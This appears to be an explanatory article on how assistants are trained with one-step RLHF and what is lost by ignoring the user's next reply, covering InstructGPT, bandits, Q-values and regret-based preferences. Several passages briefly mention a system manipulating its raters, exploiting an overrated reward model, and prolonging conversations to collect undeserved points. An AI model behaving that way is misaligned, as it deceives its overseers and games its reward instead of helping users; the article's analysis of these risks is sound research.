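# One-step training of language-model assistants: what is lost when the user's next message is left out

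## Training on one answer at a time

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude reply in writing to what people type. Developers first train the underlying model to continue text, mostly from the web, and then train it to follow instructions in a second phase called post-training. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the separate model scores highly.

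In the standard form of RLHF, the assistant writes one answer to a prompt, the answer receives a score, and the episode ends without a reply from the user. In real use, people correct misunderstandings, ask for more, act on advice and come back the next day. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee a good conversation, and asking the user a question can improve the conversation even if the question looks unhelpful by itself. Researchers disagree about whether training should account for these later effects. Some think a well-made score for a single answer can already include them, some want to train on whole conversations, and others think training on one answer at a time is a safeguard worth keeping.

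### Decision processes and bandits

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can learn, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring reward. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains the parts of an MDP with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The transition is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action. In this example, the room warms with the heater on and cools with it off. The reward is a number given at each step, here 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The last part, the discount factor γ, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

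A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an episode is the stretch of interaction over which the rewards add up. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full. At γ = 0 only the first one counts, and a thermostat trained that way has a problem in a room at 60°F. Neither action earns anything at this step, so "on" and "off" are worth the same, although only one of them leads to a warm room.

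A conversation fits the same scheme if each turn is a step. Two papers on methods for training over several turns, *Turn-PPO* (2025) and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), define the state as the full history up to the user's latest message and the action as the model's whole answer. The transition is then whatever the user writes next. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, the reward may also depend on that reply, and the conversation can end when the user sends no further message or when the user's problem is solved.

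Cai (2025) points out in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that any reinforcement learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit if actions have no effect on the next state. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, called the context, picks one action, collects one reward, and then faces a new situation that its action did not affect. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where one pull has no effect on the next. Researchers in machine translation worked this way before chat assistants existed, treating a full translated sentence as the single action and a user's rating as the reward. Cai sees "no marked algorithmic difference" between their systems and RLHF. But the assumption that actions don't affect the next state is easier to accept for translation, where the task is usually finished once the sentence is translated.

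### The InstructGPT recipe

Much of the later work starts from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built on GPT-3. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these methods in three steps.

First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers using about 13,000 prompts.

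Then came the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Only differences between these numbers carry meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

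P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this formula to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 and calls it the prevalent approach. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give a high probability to the choices the contractors made. Those choices are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

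Reinforcement learning was the last step. The model received a prompt from a pool of about 31,000 that customers had submitted, wrote an answer, and earned

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the current model gives to that answer, and π₀(y | x) the probability under the model as it stood before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is there because a reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a model that pursues the score without restraint will find answers that the reward model overrates. With β at 0.02, the value in the paper, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.05 points. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes answers that did better than expected more likely, in small steps. For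 the main InstructGPT models the team also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, to preserve performance on older language tests. (The paper uses the letter γ for the weight on this text, which has nothing to do with discounting.)

Ouyang and colleagues call this set-up "a bandit environment". It presents a random customer prompt, the model responds, and the environment returns a reward and "ends the episode". Training ran for 256,000 episodes, so each prompt came up about eight times on average. The model started from the same text each time, and its responses in one episode did not change the prompts in later ones.

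Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. But this comparison, like the training, covered only single answers to single prompts, so it could not have revealed a loss that appears only in later turns.

Post-training has since gained many more stages, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. For RLHF, the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book still describes the one-step form as standard ("No state transitions exist"), though it mentions that longer horizons are possible for conversations of several turns.

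### Tokens, turns and conversations

"Step", "next state" and "discount" can refer to events on three different scales, and papers on RLHF do not always specify which.

At the smallest scale, within a single answer, each token (a word or part of a word) can be treated as an action. The next state is then certain, because it is the text so far plus the new token. Lambert and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) both report that the discount factor γ is usually 1 at this scale, so the reward for the finished answer counts in full for its opening words. The training still takes no account of anything after the end of the answer, although a reader who sees "γ = 1" in an RLHF paper could easily conclude that it is far-sighted.

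The token steps can be treated as a single step if the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Raising the log-probability of every token in proportion to the reward is therefore the same as raising the log-probability of the whole answer. Cai shows this by writing out the gradient that training follows, and blames the token-by-token notation for a common misconception that RLHF is full reinforcement learning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues likewise that deterministic transitions and a reward at the end turn the MDP into a contextual bandit, in which the model picks one item from the set of all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that set includes about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

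Some researchers see value in treating each token as a separate step. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) find "an interesting contradiction" in the common practice of treating the reward as a bandit's, with one reward for the whole answer, while optimising token by token. They show that even a method derived for the bandit case can learn which parts of an answer earned the preference, though this assigns credit only within that answer. Neither the token version nor the bandit version includes the user's reply, so the choice between them makes no difference to the question of what happens after the answer.

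Between turns, the next state depends on the user's reply, and one user may thank the assistant for an answer that another would correct. If the assistant calls a tool, such as a search engine, the tool's output takes the place of the reply. *ATPO* (2026), a method for medical dialogue, keeps tokens and turns separate by treating tokens as "micro-actions" that together make up one "macro-action", the answer. The user's next message enters only with the following turn. The discount factor between turns is therefore separate from the one between tokens. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support conversations, credits each answer with the reward of its own turn plus the rewards of all later turns, multiplied by γ for each turn that passes. At γ = 0.9, a reward three turns away counts for 73% of its value. One-step training has no later turns to count, which amounts to γ = 0 between turns,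 though the same training run can have γ = 1 between tokens.

Training on long conversations is still one-step training if each answer is scored only on its own. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) describes a scheme that treats every turn as a separate one-step problem with its own comparison, and calls it a naive extension of RLHF. It objects that only the full conversation shows whether the goal was reached. Judging turns one by one can also mislead, because the quality of an answer may depend heavily on what the model does afterwards. For example, a question that would help the model give good advice is worth little if the model never gives that advice.

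Other effects outlast the conversation. A user may come to trust the assistant, learn something from it or lean on it too much, and this can affect later conversations. Answers can also influence later training. The customer prompts for InstructGPT came mainly from people who were trying out an earlier version of the model, and Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the comparison and reinforcement steps indefinitely, with fresh answers from the latest model each time. This loop was weak in their own project, since most of the comparisons were of answers from models trained only by imitation. Whole-conversation training does not normally account for effects beyond the conversation either. The sum in *MICA*, for example, stops at the last turn. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the concern that a system might have an incentive to manipulate the people who give feedback, so that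 their feedback becomes easier to satisfy. The strength of such an incentive depends partly on whether an action gets credit for later feedback, and on which conversation that feedback comes from.

### What the prompt already contains

In one-step training, a prompt can still include several earlier turns, as some of InstructGPT's did. About 8% of the prompts in its comparison data were chats, averaging 386 tokens, against 89 for open questions. One example in the paper describes a friendly assistant, then gives an exchange of greetings and a message from a user who wants to cancel a subscription. The model receives all of this as a single text to continue. Lambert shows how current systems do the same with a template that joins the messages and marks who is speaking.

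A model trained on prompts that include earlier messages can learn to use what the user said three messages ago, such as by continuing an earlier topic or respecting an earlier wish. But one-step training omits everything that comes after the model's answer.

A second, less obvious omission is the policy's effect on which states it is trained on. Cai compares the gradient of full reinforcement learning with that of RLHF. The full gradient averages over the states that the current policy brings about, and a good policy earns reward partly by steering towards states where more reward is available. In RLHF, the average is over prompts from a fixed collection, and any earlier turns in those prompts come from whoever wrote them, perhaps a customer or an older model. If training made an assistant more inclined to guess, users would correct it more often, but the collection would contain no more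 corrections than before, so the assistant would get no extra practice at recovering from its wrong guesses.

### A clarifying question, worked through

Two quantities make it possible to say exactly what changes when later turns count. The Q-value of an answer is the total reward to expect from giving that answer now and following a certain policy afterwards:

Q(answer) = reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

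The value of a state is the average Q-value of the answers the policy would give there, weighted by how often it gives each one. The advantage of an answer is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so it measures how much better or worse the answer is than the policy's average answer. Under the best policy, the best answer has an advantage of 0 and every worse answer has a negative advantage.

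In one-step training, the second part of the Q-value is zero, so an answer's Q-value equals its reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that the original derivation of direct preference optimization, a popular method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this equality.

In an invented example, a user asks for the population of Georgia. There is a 60% chance that the user means the country and a 40% chance that they mean the US state. The assistant can either give the country's population at once or ask which Georgia the user means. The conversation lasts one more turn either way.

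Answering at once earns 0.6 now. In the next turn it earns 1.0 if the guess was right and only 0.3 if it was wrong, because the user has to explain and start over. The average for the next turn is therefore 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. Asking earns 0.4 now and 1.0 in the next turn, because a question doesn't help the user right away.

| | Reward now | Expected reward next turn | Q-value at γ = 0 | Q-value at γ = 1 | Advantage at γ = 1, best policy |
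|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 1.32 | −0.08 |
| Ask which is meant | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 0 |

Answering scores higher than asking at γ = 0 (0.6 to 0.4), but asking scores higher at γ = 1 (1.40 to 1.32). The two scores are equal when 0.6 + 0.72γ = 0.4 + γ, which gives γ ≈ 0.71.

For a model that so far answers and asks equally often, changing γ from 0 to 1 reverses the effect of training, even though the user and the ratings stay the same. At γ = 0, the value of the state is 0.5, so answering has an advantage of +0.1 and asking one of −0.1, and training makes questions rarer. At γ = 1, the value is 1.36, so the advantage is −0.04 for answering and +0.04 for asking, and training makes questions more common.

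At γ = 1, asking beats answering at once only if the next turn earns less than 0.5 after a wrong guess. If a wrong guess were easy to correct and the next turn still earned 0.9, answering at once would total 1.56 and beat asking at γ = 1 as well as at γ = 0. When the later turn counts, then, the choice depends on how much a mistake harms the user. At γ = 0 that harm plays no part unless the people who rate the answers have already allowed for it. They may well do so to some extent, since the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors for the final evaluations list asking for clarification as helpful behaviour when an instruction is "too confusing". If a rater thought ahead and gave the question more than 0.6, asking would win even in one-step training.

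## Why developers leave out the user's reply, and where they now include it

One-step training began with tasks that ended after one output. Developers kept it when they moved to chat, partly because it had worked well and partly because including the user's reply takes a lot of resources.

### From summaries to chat

OpenAI researchers first tried the recipe on short texts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24, either in a positive mood or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts. Contractors picked the best of four outputs for each input, and a reward model learned from their picks. The language model then trained on two million episodes, each consisting of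 one input and one output. For the continuation tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough for people to prefer the new model's text to the original model's in 86% to 88% of cases.

Summarization tasks don't include a user's reply, because the reader of a summary doesn't answer it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) defined a good summary of a Reddit post as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Each episode ended when the model produced its end-of-text token. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate such summaries. The method had therefore already produced a strong result when OpenAI applied it to customers' instructions in InstructGPT.

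Chat came next, and here the task no longer ended after one output. To collect comparisons for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, and had the model write several alternatives, which the trainers ranked. Because the alternatives were new, no user had replied to them, and the trainers could only imagine how the user would react.

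The announcement also lists as a limitation that the model usually guessed what the user meant by an ambiguous request, when ideally it would have asked a clarifying question. OpenAI doesn't blame one-step training for this. The Georgia example shows how one-step training could produce this habit, but the model could also have picked it up from the conversations it learned to imitate.

Anthropic's procedure came closer to a real conversation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible answers at every turn, and chose the one to continue with. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. The worker replied to the chosen answer, so the choice affected what came next. But workers chose before seeing where either answer would lead, and later turns became part of the prompt for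 the next comparison without changing the earlier choice.

The choices still affected which situations ended up in the data. Workers testing helpfulness picked the better answer each time, so their conversations tended to improve, while workers trying to provoke harmful behaviour picked the worse answer, so theirs tended to deteriorate. The Anthropic team believed this difference made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others let workers steer towards the better answer in both cases.

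### What a reply would cost

In one-step training, an answer has no effect on the next prompt, so developers can collect prompts once, reuse them, and process many in parallel. They can also draw several answers to the same prompt, which some popular algorithms require. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, compares each answer's score with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. Two conversations that start from the same prompt have usually diverged by the third turn, so their third answers respond to different conversations. A developer could save a conversation and branch from it, but each branch needs its own later turns. Branching sixteen ways at each of five turns would produce about a million conversations from a single opening message.

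Training on the user's reply also requires someone to write it. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected about 60,000 human judgements and ran two million episodes, about 33 per judgement. This was possible because a reward model stood in for the rater, but the recipe had no model to stand in for a user. In one version of the experiment, contractors rated new outputs while the model trained, and training had to pause whenever they fell behind. People preferred the Reddit summaries from this version 71% of the time over those from a version that used only ratings collected beforehand. Stiennon and colleagues still moved entirely to collecting ratings in large batches, one of two changes they made to improve the quality of the data. Replies can't be put off in this way, because the conversation can't continue without them. A user simulator removes the wait, but the assistant is then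 trained on a language model's imitation of how people behave.

Even single answers are hard for raters to judge. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four outputs (chance would be 25%). Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time when choosing between two (chance would be 50%). Whole conversations take longer to read and yield fewer judgements. At four comparisons per conversation, the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's first dataset came from roughly 11,000 conversations. If workers had compared finished conversations in pairs, using each conversation once, they would have produced 5,500 judgements. Some of those judgements would also have reflected differences in what the users wrote.

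Long episodes also make credit assignment noisier. Suppose a good first answer raises the total reward by a fixed amount, and each of ten turns adds independent noise of the same variance. The total then has ten times the noise variance of a single turn, so detecting the effect of the first answer takes about ten times as many episodes. Each episode is also ten times as long, so learning about that one answer takes about a hundred times as much text, although the same text also teaches the model something about its later answers.

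Training over several turns can also break down. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) applied PPO and GRPO to whole episodes of up to five turns, training models with half a billion parameters on three small games and a model with three billion parameters on a simulated web shop. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, results improved at first and then collapsed. The models' reasoning was varied in early attempts but was reduced to a few repeated phrases in later ones, a failure the researchers call the "Echo Trap".

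There were warning signs before the collapse. In Frozen Lake, a grid game with slippery ice, the spread of rewards under PPO fell sharply at step 40 of training, but the average reward did not collapse until step 90. Sudden spikes in the size of the updates came later, and runs rarely recovered after them. Training only on the 75% of starting positions where the model's results varied most delayed the collapse in Frozen Lake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping only the most variable 50% prevented it. In Sokoban, the success rate rose from 12% with one move per turn to 34% with six, then fell to 22% with seven, which Wang and colleagues attributed to noise and diluted feedback.

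These results are weaker evidence against long episodes than they may seem. One of the games in which training collapsed was a choice between two gambles, which takes a single turn. The model's written reasoning shrank in that game as well, from 66 tokens to 18. In the web shop, which takes several turns, both algorithms kept improving, so episode length alone can't explain the failures. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, and none of the four environments included a person who replies. *RAGEN* gives developers a reason to expect trouble if they apply one-step algorithms to longer episodes unchanged, but it doesn't show how much trouble a large assistant would have with real conversations.

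### Within one answer

The set-up also has a technical defence, which is that treating an answer as one action loses nothing inside the answer. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, build a training method on this point. They treat the full answer as a single "arm" of a bandit and look for a new model π′ that satisfies, as closely as possible,

ln [π′(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x)] − ln [π′(y₂ | x) / π(y₂ | x)] = η [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]

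Here π is the current model, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to the same prompt x, r is the reward, and η sets the step size. If y₁ scores one point more than y₂ and η is 0.5, the odds of y₁ against y₂ should rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The equation compares two answers because the exact formula for the best update contains a term that is very hard to compute. That term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the formula for one answer is subtracted from the formula for the other.

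Gao and colleagues prove that if training solves each of these fitting problems well, the resulting policy can compete with any policy whose answers the collected data cover. They note that the method extends to any process with deterministic transitions, which includes writing an answer but not holding a conversation. The proof also takes the reward as given, and the method will optimise even a reward that ignores what happens after the answer.

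If single tokens need no separate treatment, developers should be able to drop the "critic", a model that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Back to Basics*. PPO typically keeps up to four models in memory: the model being trained, the starting model used to penalize drift, the reward model and the critic. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, needs no critic. It raises or lowers the log-probability of the whole answer in proportion to the reward minus a baseline. In a variant called RLOO, the baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the reward minus the baseline is 6 − 2 = 4 for the best answer and 1 − 3.67 = −2.67 for the worst.

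The simplest algorithm beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across all the datasets and starting models in the study, and RLOO also beat PPO. In a separate test, Ahmadian and colleagues varied how much PPO relied on the critic's predictions instead of the actual final reward. Its reward fell as it relied more on the predictions.

They explain that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the updates are not very noisy and a critic mainly adds errors. They add that in a highly random environment, reducing noise can be worth some error. A user's replies would introduce that kind of randomness. The results in *RAGEN* don't settle whether a critic would then help. PPO stayed stable longer than GRPO, which has no critic, in Sokoban and in the game of gambles. GRPO was steadier in Frozen Lake, possibly because the slippery ice makes the value of a position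 hard to predict. The success of plain REINFORCE is therefore good evidence about training on single answers, but little evidence about which algorithm would suit conversations.

*RL in Name Only?* draws a harsher conclusion from the same simplification. It argues that reinforcement learning of the DeepSeek-R1 kind is close to filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which a model writes many answers, a program checks them, and the model learns to imitate the correct ones. The argument starts from GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of the answers in a group is correct, GRPO gives every token of a correct answer the advantage

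√((1 − p) / p)

and every token of a wrong answer the advantage

−√(p / (1 − p))

When a quarter of the answers are correct, the weights are +1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. The paper then drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model and assumes that no update is large enough to trigger PPO-style limits. The resulting rule makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Filtered fine-tuning does the same if it also learns from the wrong answers, but it gives both kinds equal weight.

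The experiments suggest that GRPO and filtered fine-tuning are similar but not equivalent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with filtered fine-tuning. On the arithmetic game Countdown, a smaller Qwen model reached 71.4% with GRPO and 65.9% with the filtered method. A Llama model tested on harder mathematics did better with the filtered method, scoring 49.4% compared with 34.0% for GRPO. Filtered fine-tuning also still trains the model on its own fresh answers, unlike ordinary imitation of human text.

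The same paper describes a case where something does get lost within an answer. The original GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalized 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.0025 per token if it is 400 tokens long. This favors longer wrong answers, and wrong answers on Countdown did get much longer later in training. The cause is the division by length rather than the bandit view, since REINFORCE applied to the whole answer adds up the tokens' log-probabilities without dividing.

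Another objection is to using the entire text so far as the state, as language-model training usually does. That text contains everything relevant but also a lot that isn't. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, argue that models learn far better from a compact description of the current situation, such as the position on a board. Their simplest example is a lock that opens after ten correct choices in a row and resets after any mistake. A small network given its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps. A similar network given only its own past choices had not opened the lock after 800,000 steps. The lock has only ten positions, but the number of possible histories doubles with every choice.

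The effect was also large in puzzles. A Qwen model with four billion parameters solved 76% of Sokoban puzzles when it was given only the current board, and about 2% when it was given the starting board and its own moves. In Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the figures were 75% and less than 1%. In Sudoku both versions did well. A third version, which was given the current board and all the earlier boards and moves, solved 57% of Sokoban and 44% of Futoshiki puzzles. Much of the gain came from showing the model the current board, and the rest came from leaving out the earlier boards and moves.

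Yuan and Xie also prove limits on how far a trained model can fall short of the best policy. They assume deterministic transitions, reasonably accurate estimates of each action's advantage, and a program or model that predicts the next state with an error rate of at most ε. For a model that learns from histories, the limit can grow exponentially with the number of steps H. For a model that learns from states, it depends on how well training covers the states that matter, plus a term of 2H³ε for prediction errors. With ten steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that term is 2, out of a maximum total reward of 10. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't prove that learning from histories is always slow.

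The puzzle results also depend on having the models give their next move without writing out any reasoning, because a model that reasons in text tends to work out the board for itself. Assistants that do reason in text may therefore gain less from the change. In conversations, no program can compute what a user currently wants or believes the way it can update a Sokoban board. Yuan and Xie suggest applying their method to code debugging, with the current code and its error logs as the state. Their proposal changes how the model's input represents the past, so training could still fail to credit an answer for what the user does next.

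### Training practice in 2026

Much of the research literature still treats a single answer as a complete episode. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the basic formulation, and finds that nearly all methods assign credit from the final result and that methods without a critic dominate. But developers now combine so many kinds of training that no single label fits a whole model.

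Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions has become much more common, and in its basic form it is one-step. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes in detail, trained on about a million examples for imitation and a million preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 put far more of its training into reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Leaving out the user's reply loses little here, because a correct solution stays correct whatever the user says next. The reply matters more in R1's last stage, which also used reward models for general preferences. For instance, it may not be clear whether an explanation helped until the user asks a follow-up question.

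Training for coding agents that use tools now includes real next states. When an agent runs a test that fails, the error message is a consequence of its own action, and it has to respond to that message. Wang and colleagues define the goal of such training as the expected reward of the whole sequence of states and actions, so an early step can earn credit for a much later success. This is multi-step training, but the credit is often crude. With GRPO, their method gives a whole attempt one score and applies it to every token the model wrote.

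Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task and half of them succeed. Every step in a successful attempt then gets an advantage of +1, and every step in a failed one gets −1. If a useless web search appears in four successes and four failures, its advantages sum to zero. If by chance it appears in five successes and three failures, they sum to +2, and training makes the search more common. These chance differences cancel out over many tasks, but the model needs more attempts to learn which steps mattered. Methods that assign credit to individual turns try to reduce the number of extra attempts.

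Agents feature prominently in the training recipes of 2026. Lambert describes a pattern in which developers train separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to learn from all of them. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten each. GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before this final step. These outlines give the order of the stages but don't specify how each developer divides the reward among an agent's steps. Agent training also doesn't necessarily involve the user any more than before. If a user sets a task and the episode ends when the agent finishes it, the agent gets credit for dealing with error messages but not for how the user reacts to the finished work.

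Only training with simulated or real users puts the user's reply itself into the episode. Research methods such as *MICA* and *ATPO* count later turns in emotional-support and medical conversations. It is less clear how widely commercial assistants are trained this way. None of the recipes that Lambert presents as canonical, from InstructGPT to GLM-5, lists a separate stage in which a user replies and the earlier answer gets credit for the result. This is weak evidence that developers don't train this way, since the outlines are brief and a developer could include such conversations in a stage with a more general name.

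Real users also contribute to training in other ways. For example, OpenAI asked the first users of ChatGPT to report problematic outputs through the interface. But a user who reports an output is judging a single answer, much as a contractor does when ranking answers. The report contributes to whole-conversation training only if the developer also uses it to assign credit or blame to the earlier answers.

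Lambert writes that, as of 2026, ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published recipes what share of that training stops after one answer, or whether a simulated user ever replies.

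## The view that one-step training is enough if the reward looks ahead

One-step training leaves out the user's reply, but an answer's score can still account for how the conversation is likely to continue. A chess player who knew the exact chance of winning after every possible move could play perfectly by always picking the move with the highest chance, without working out any further moves. Similarly, if each answer's score included everything the answer leads to, an assistant that maximised the score of its present answer would also produce the best conversation. On this view, the one-step set-up is sound, and developers should put their effort into designing the score.

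A score of this kind is a Q-value. An advantage would work equally well, because it differs from the Q-value only by the value of the state, which is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Getting such scores is the hard part. Raters may already supply them without anyone noticing, or developers can estimate them from logged conversations. In some tasks, the future may also depend so little on the present answer that the immediate reward is good enough.

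### What a preference expresses

A reward model learns from people's comparisons, so the meaning of its scores depends on what people had in mind when comparing. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two accounts of what people have in mind.

Most work assumes that people compare stretches of behaviour, or segments, by the total reward collected within each one, called its partial return. The partial return replaces the score in the formula that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. When each segment contains one answer, the partial return and the score are the same.

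The other account is that people compare how far each segment departs from the best course. The regret of an action is its optimal advantage, meaning its advantage under the best policy, with the sign reversed. A segment's regret is the sum over its actions, and

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret of 1 − regret of 2))

The two accounts predict different choices in a maze where the walker loses one point for every step until reaching the goal. Suppose two segments start from the same point, and one goes two steps towards the goal while the other goes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so on the first account people would choose between them at random. The segment towards the goal has a regret of 0, and the other has a regret of 4, for the two steps away and the two steps back. On the second account, people would therefore prefer the segment towards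 the goal 98% of the time.

Regret also doesn't depend on luck, because a Q-value averages over everything that could happen next. A rater who can estimate that average can therefore judge an answer by its regret before the user replies.

Some evidence suggests that people's preferences do follow regret. Knox and colleagues report that their earlier paper, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), found that the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than partial return did, and that learning with it took fewer comparisons. The 2022 paper also proves that regret-based preferences are "identifiable", meaning that unlimited comparisons would pin down a reward function with the right optimal policies, which is not true of partial return.

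In InstructGPT's comparisons, each segment was a single answer, so the discounted sum of rewards is just that answer's reward, whatever the value of γ. The comparisons therefore fit γ = 0 and γ = 1 equally well, although the two can lead to opposite policies. Under partial return, the developer has to pick γ without help from the data. Standard RLHF in effect sets γ to 0, which Knox and colleagues call "an unexplained decision". There are practical reasons for using 0, such as the cost of getting users to reply, but they don't make it the right value for a conversation.

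If raters judge by regret, the problem goes away. Differences between the reward model's scores then come to match differences in optimal advantage, so the model approximates the optimal advantage, even though its developers call its scores rewards.

### Why the highest score is then the best choice

Treating an advantage as a reward sounds like a mistake that would count the future twice. The proof that it does no harm takes only a few steps. Suppose someone pays out the optimal advantages as rewards. None of them is above 0, so no sequence of actions can earn more than 0 in total. Always taking the best action earns exactly 0, so under the best policy every state has a value of 0. The Q-value of an action is then

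Q(action) = advantage + γ × 0 = advantage

for any γ. The action with the highest immediate score is also the best action in the long run, and it is the same action that was best under the original reward. For the question about Georgia, even training at γ = 0 would then teach the assistant to ask.

The discount factor still matters, however, because the original advantages depend on how much weight later rewards get. Here the raters set that weight implicitly. A rater who cares only about the next minute would give the same answer a different advantage from one who cares about the user's whole week.

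Knox and colleagues tested the theory in small, randomly generated gridworlds, with 30 to 100 per experiment. A program generated all the preferences from the regret model, so the experiments show what follows if people judge by regret but don't test whether people actually do.

The proof requires the best action in every state to score exactly 0, but learned scores contain errors. When the team shifted the scores so that the best one in each state was 0, picking the highest score and running full reinforcement learning on the scores gave the same results in 90 gridworlds. Without the shift, results could differ a lot. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score fits the preferences just as well. But that amount can change the behavior of an agent that maximizes its total score. If the scores are a little too high, the agent can gain by walking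 in circles forever, and if they are too low, it heads for the nearest exit. Across 1,080 training runs, the total score of the highest-scoring loop strongly predicted which approach did better.

The team could reduce the problem by including segments that continue past the end of the task, with no reward for the extra steps. Picking the action with the highest learned advantage was simpler, and it also led to the fastest learning in a comparison across 100 gridworlds. Reinforcement learning on the learned advantages came second, ahead of reinforcement learning on the true reward. A language model can't skip reinforcement learning in the same way, because it can't score every possible answer and pick the best, so its training is partly a search for high-scoring answers.

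Raising γ on an existing reward model trained on single answers is not a safe way to make an assistant more far-sighted, because a constant error in the scores can then affect what the assistant learns. Suppose the scores are two points too high on every prompt. This makes no difference in one-step training. But if a developer added up the scores over a conversation, each extra turn would add two undeserved points, and the assistant could raise its total by prolonging the conversation.

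Knox and colleagues argue for the regret reading of chat training without having run experiments on language models. They derive the same training algorithm from a different assumption about raters, so the success of ChatGPT doesn't favor either assumption. On their conference poster, they ask whether it is possible "that annotators give regret-based preferences" and that engineers apply the regret model without knowing it. Answering that would require evidence about raters.

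Even a rater with perfect foresight might give scores that don't suit the assistant in training. Regret compares an answer with the best course and assumes the best possible follow-up, but the assistant may follow up badly. For instance, a clarifying question is worth little if the assistant ignores the reply. Such an assistant needs the Q-value for its own later behaviour.

### Learning the score from logged conversations

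*Iterative Policy Optimization*, by researchers at Meta, estimates exactly that Q-value, and takes it from conversations that the assistant has already had. The method suits companies that deploy an assistant, log its conversations for days or weeks, retrain it and deploy it again. A sales assistant is a natural example. The customer either buys something or doesn't, and nobody knows which until the end. Each round goes as follows:

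1. Deploy the current assistant and log a batch of complete conversations.
2. Label every answer with its return, which is the reward from that turn plus the discounted rewards from all later turns.
3. Train a model to predict the return from the conversation so far and the answer.
4. Run ordinary one-step training, here with GRPO, using this model as the reward model.
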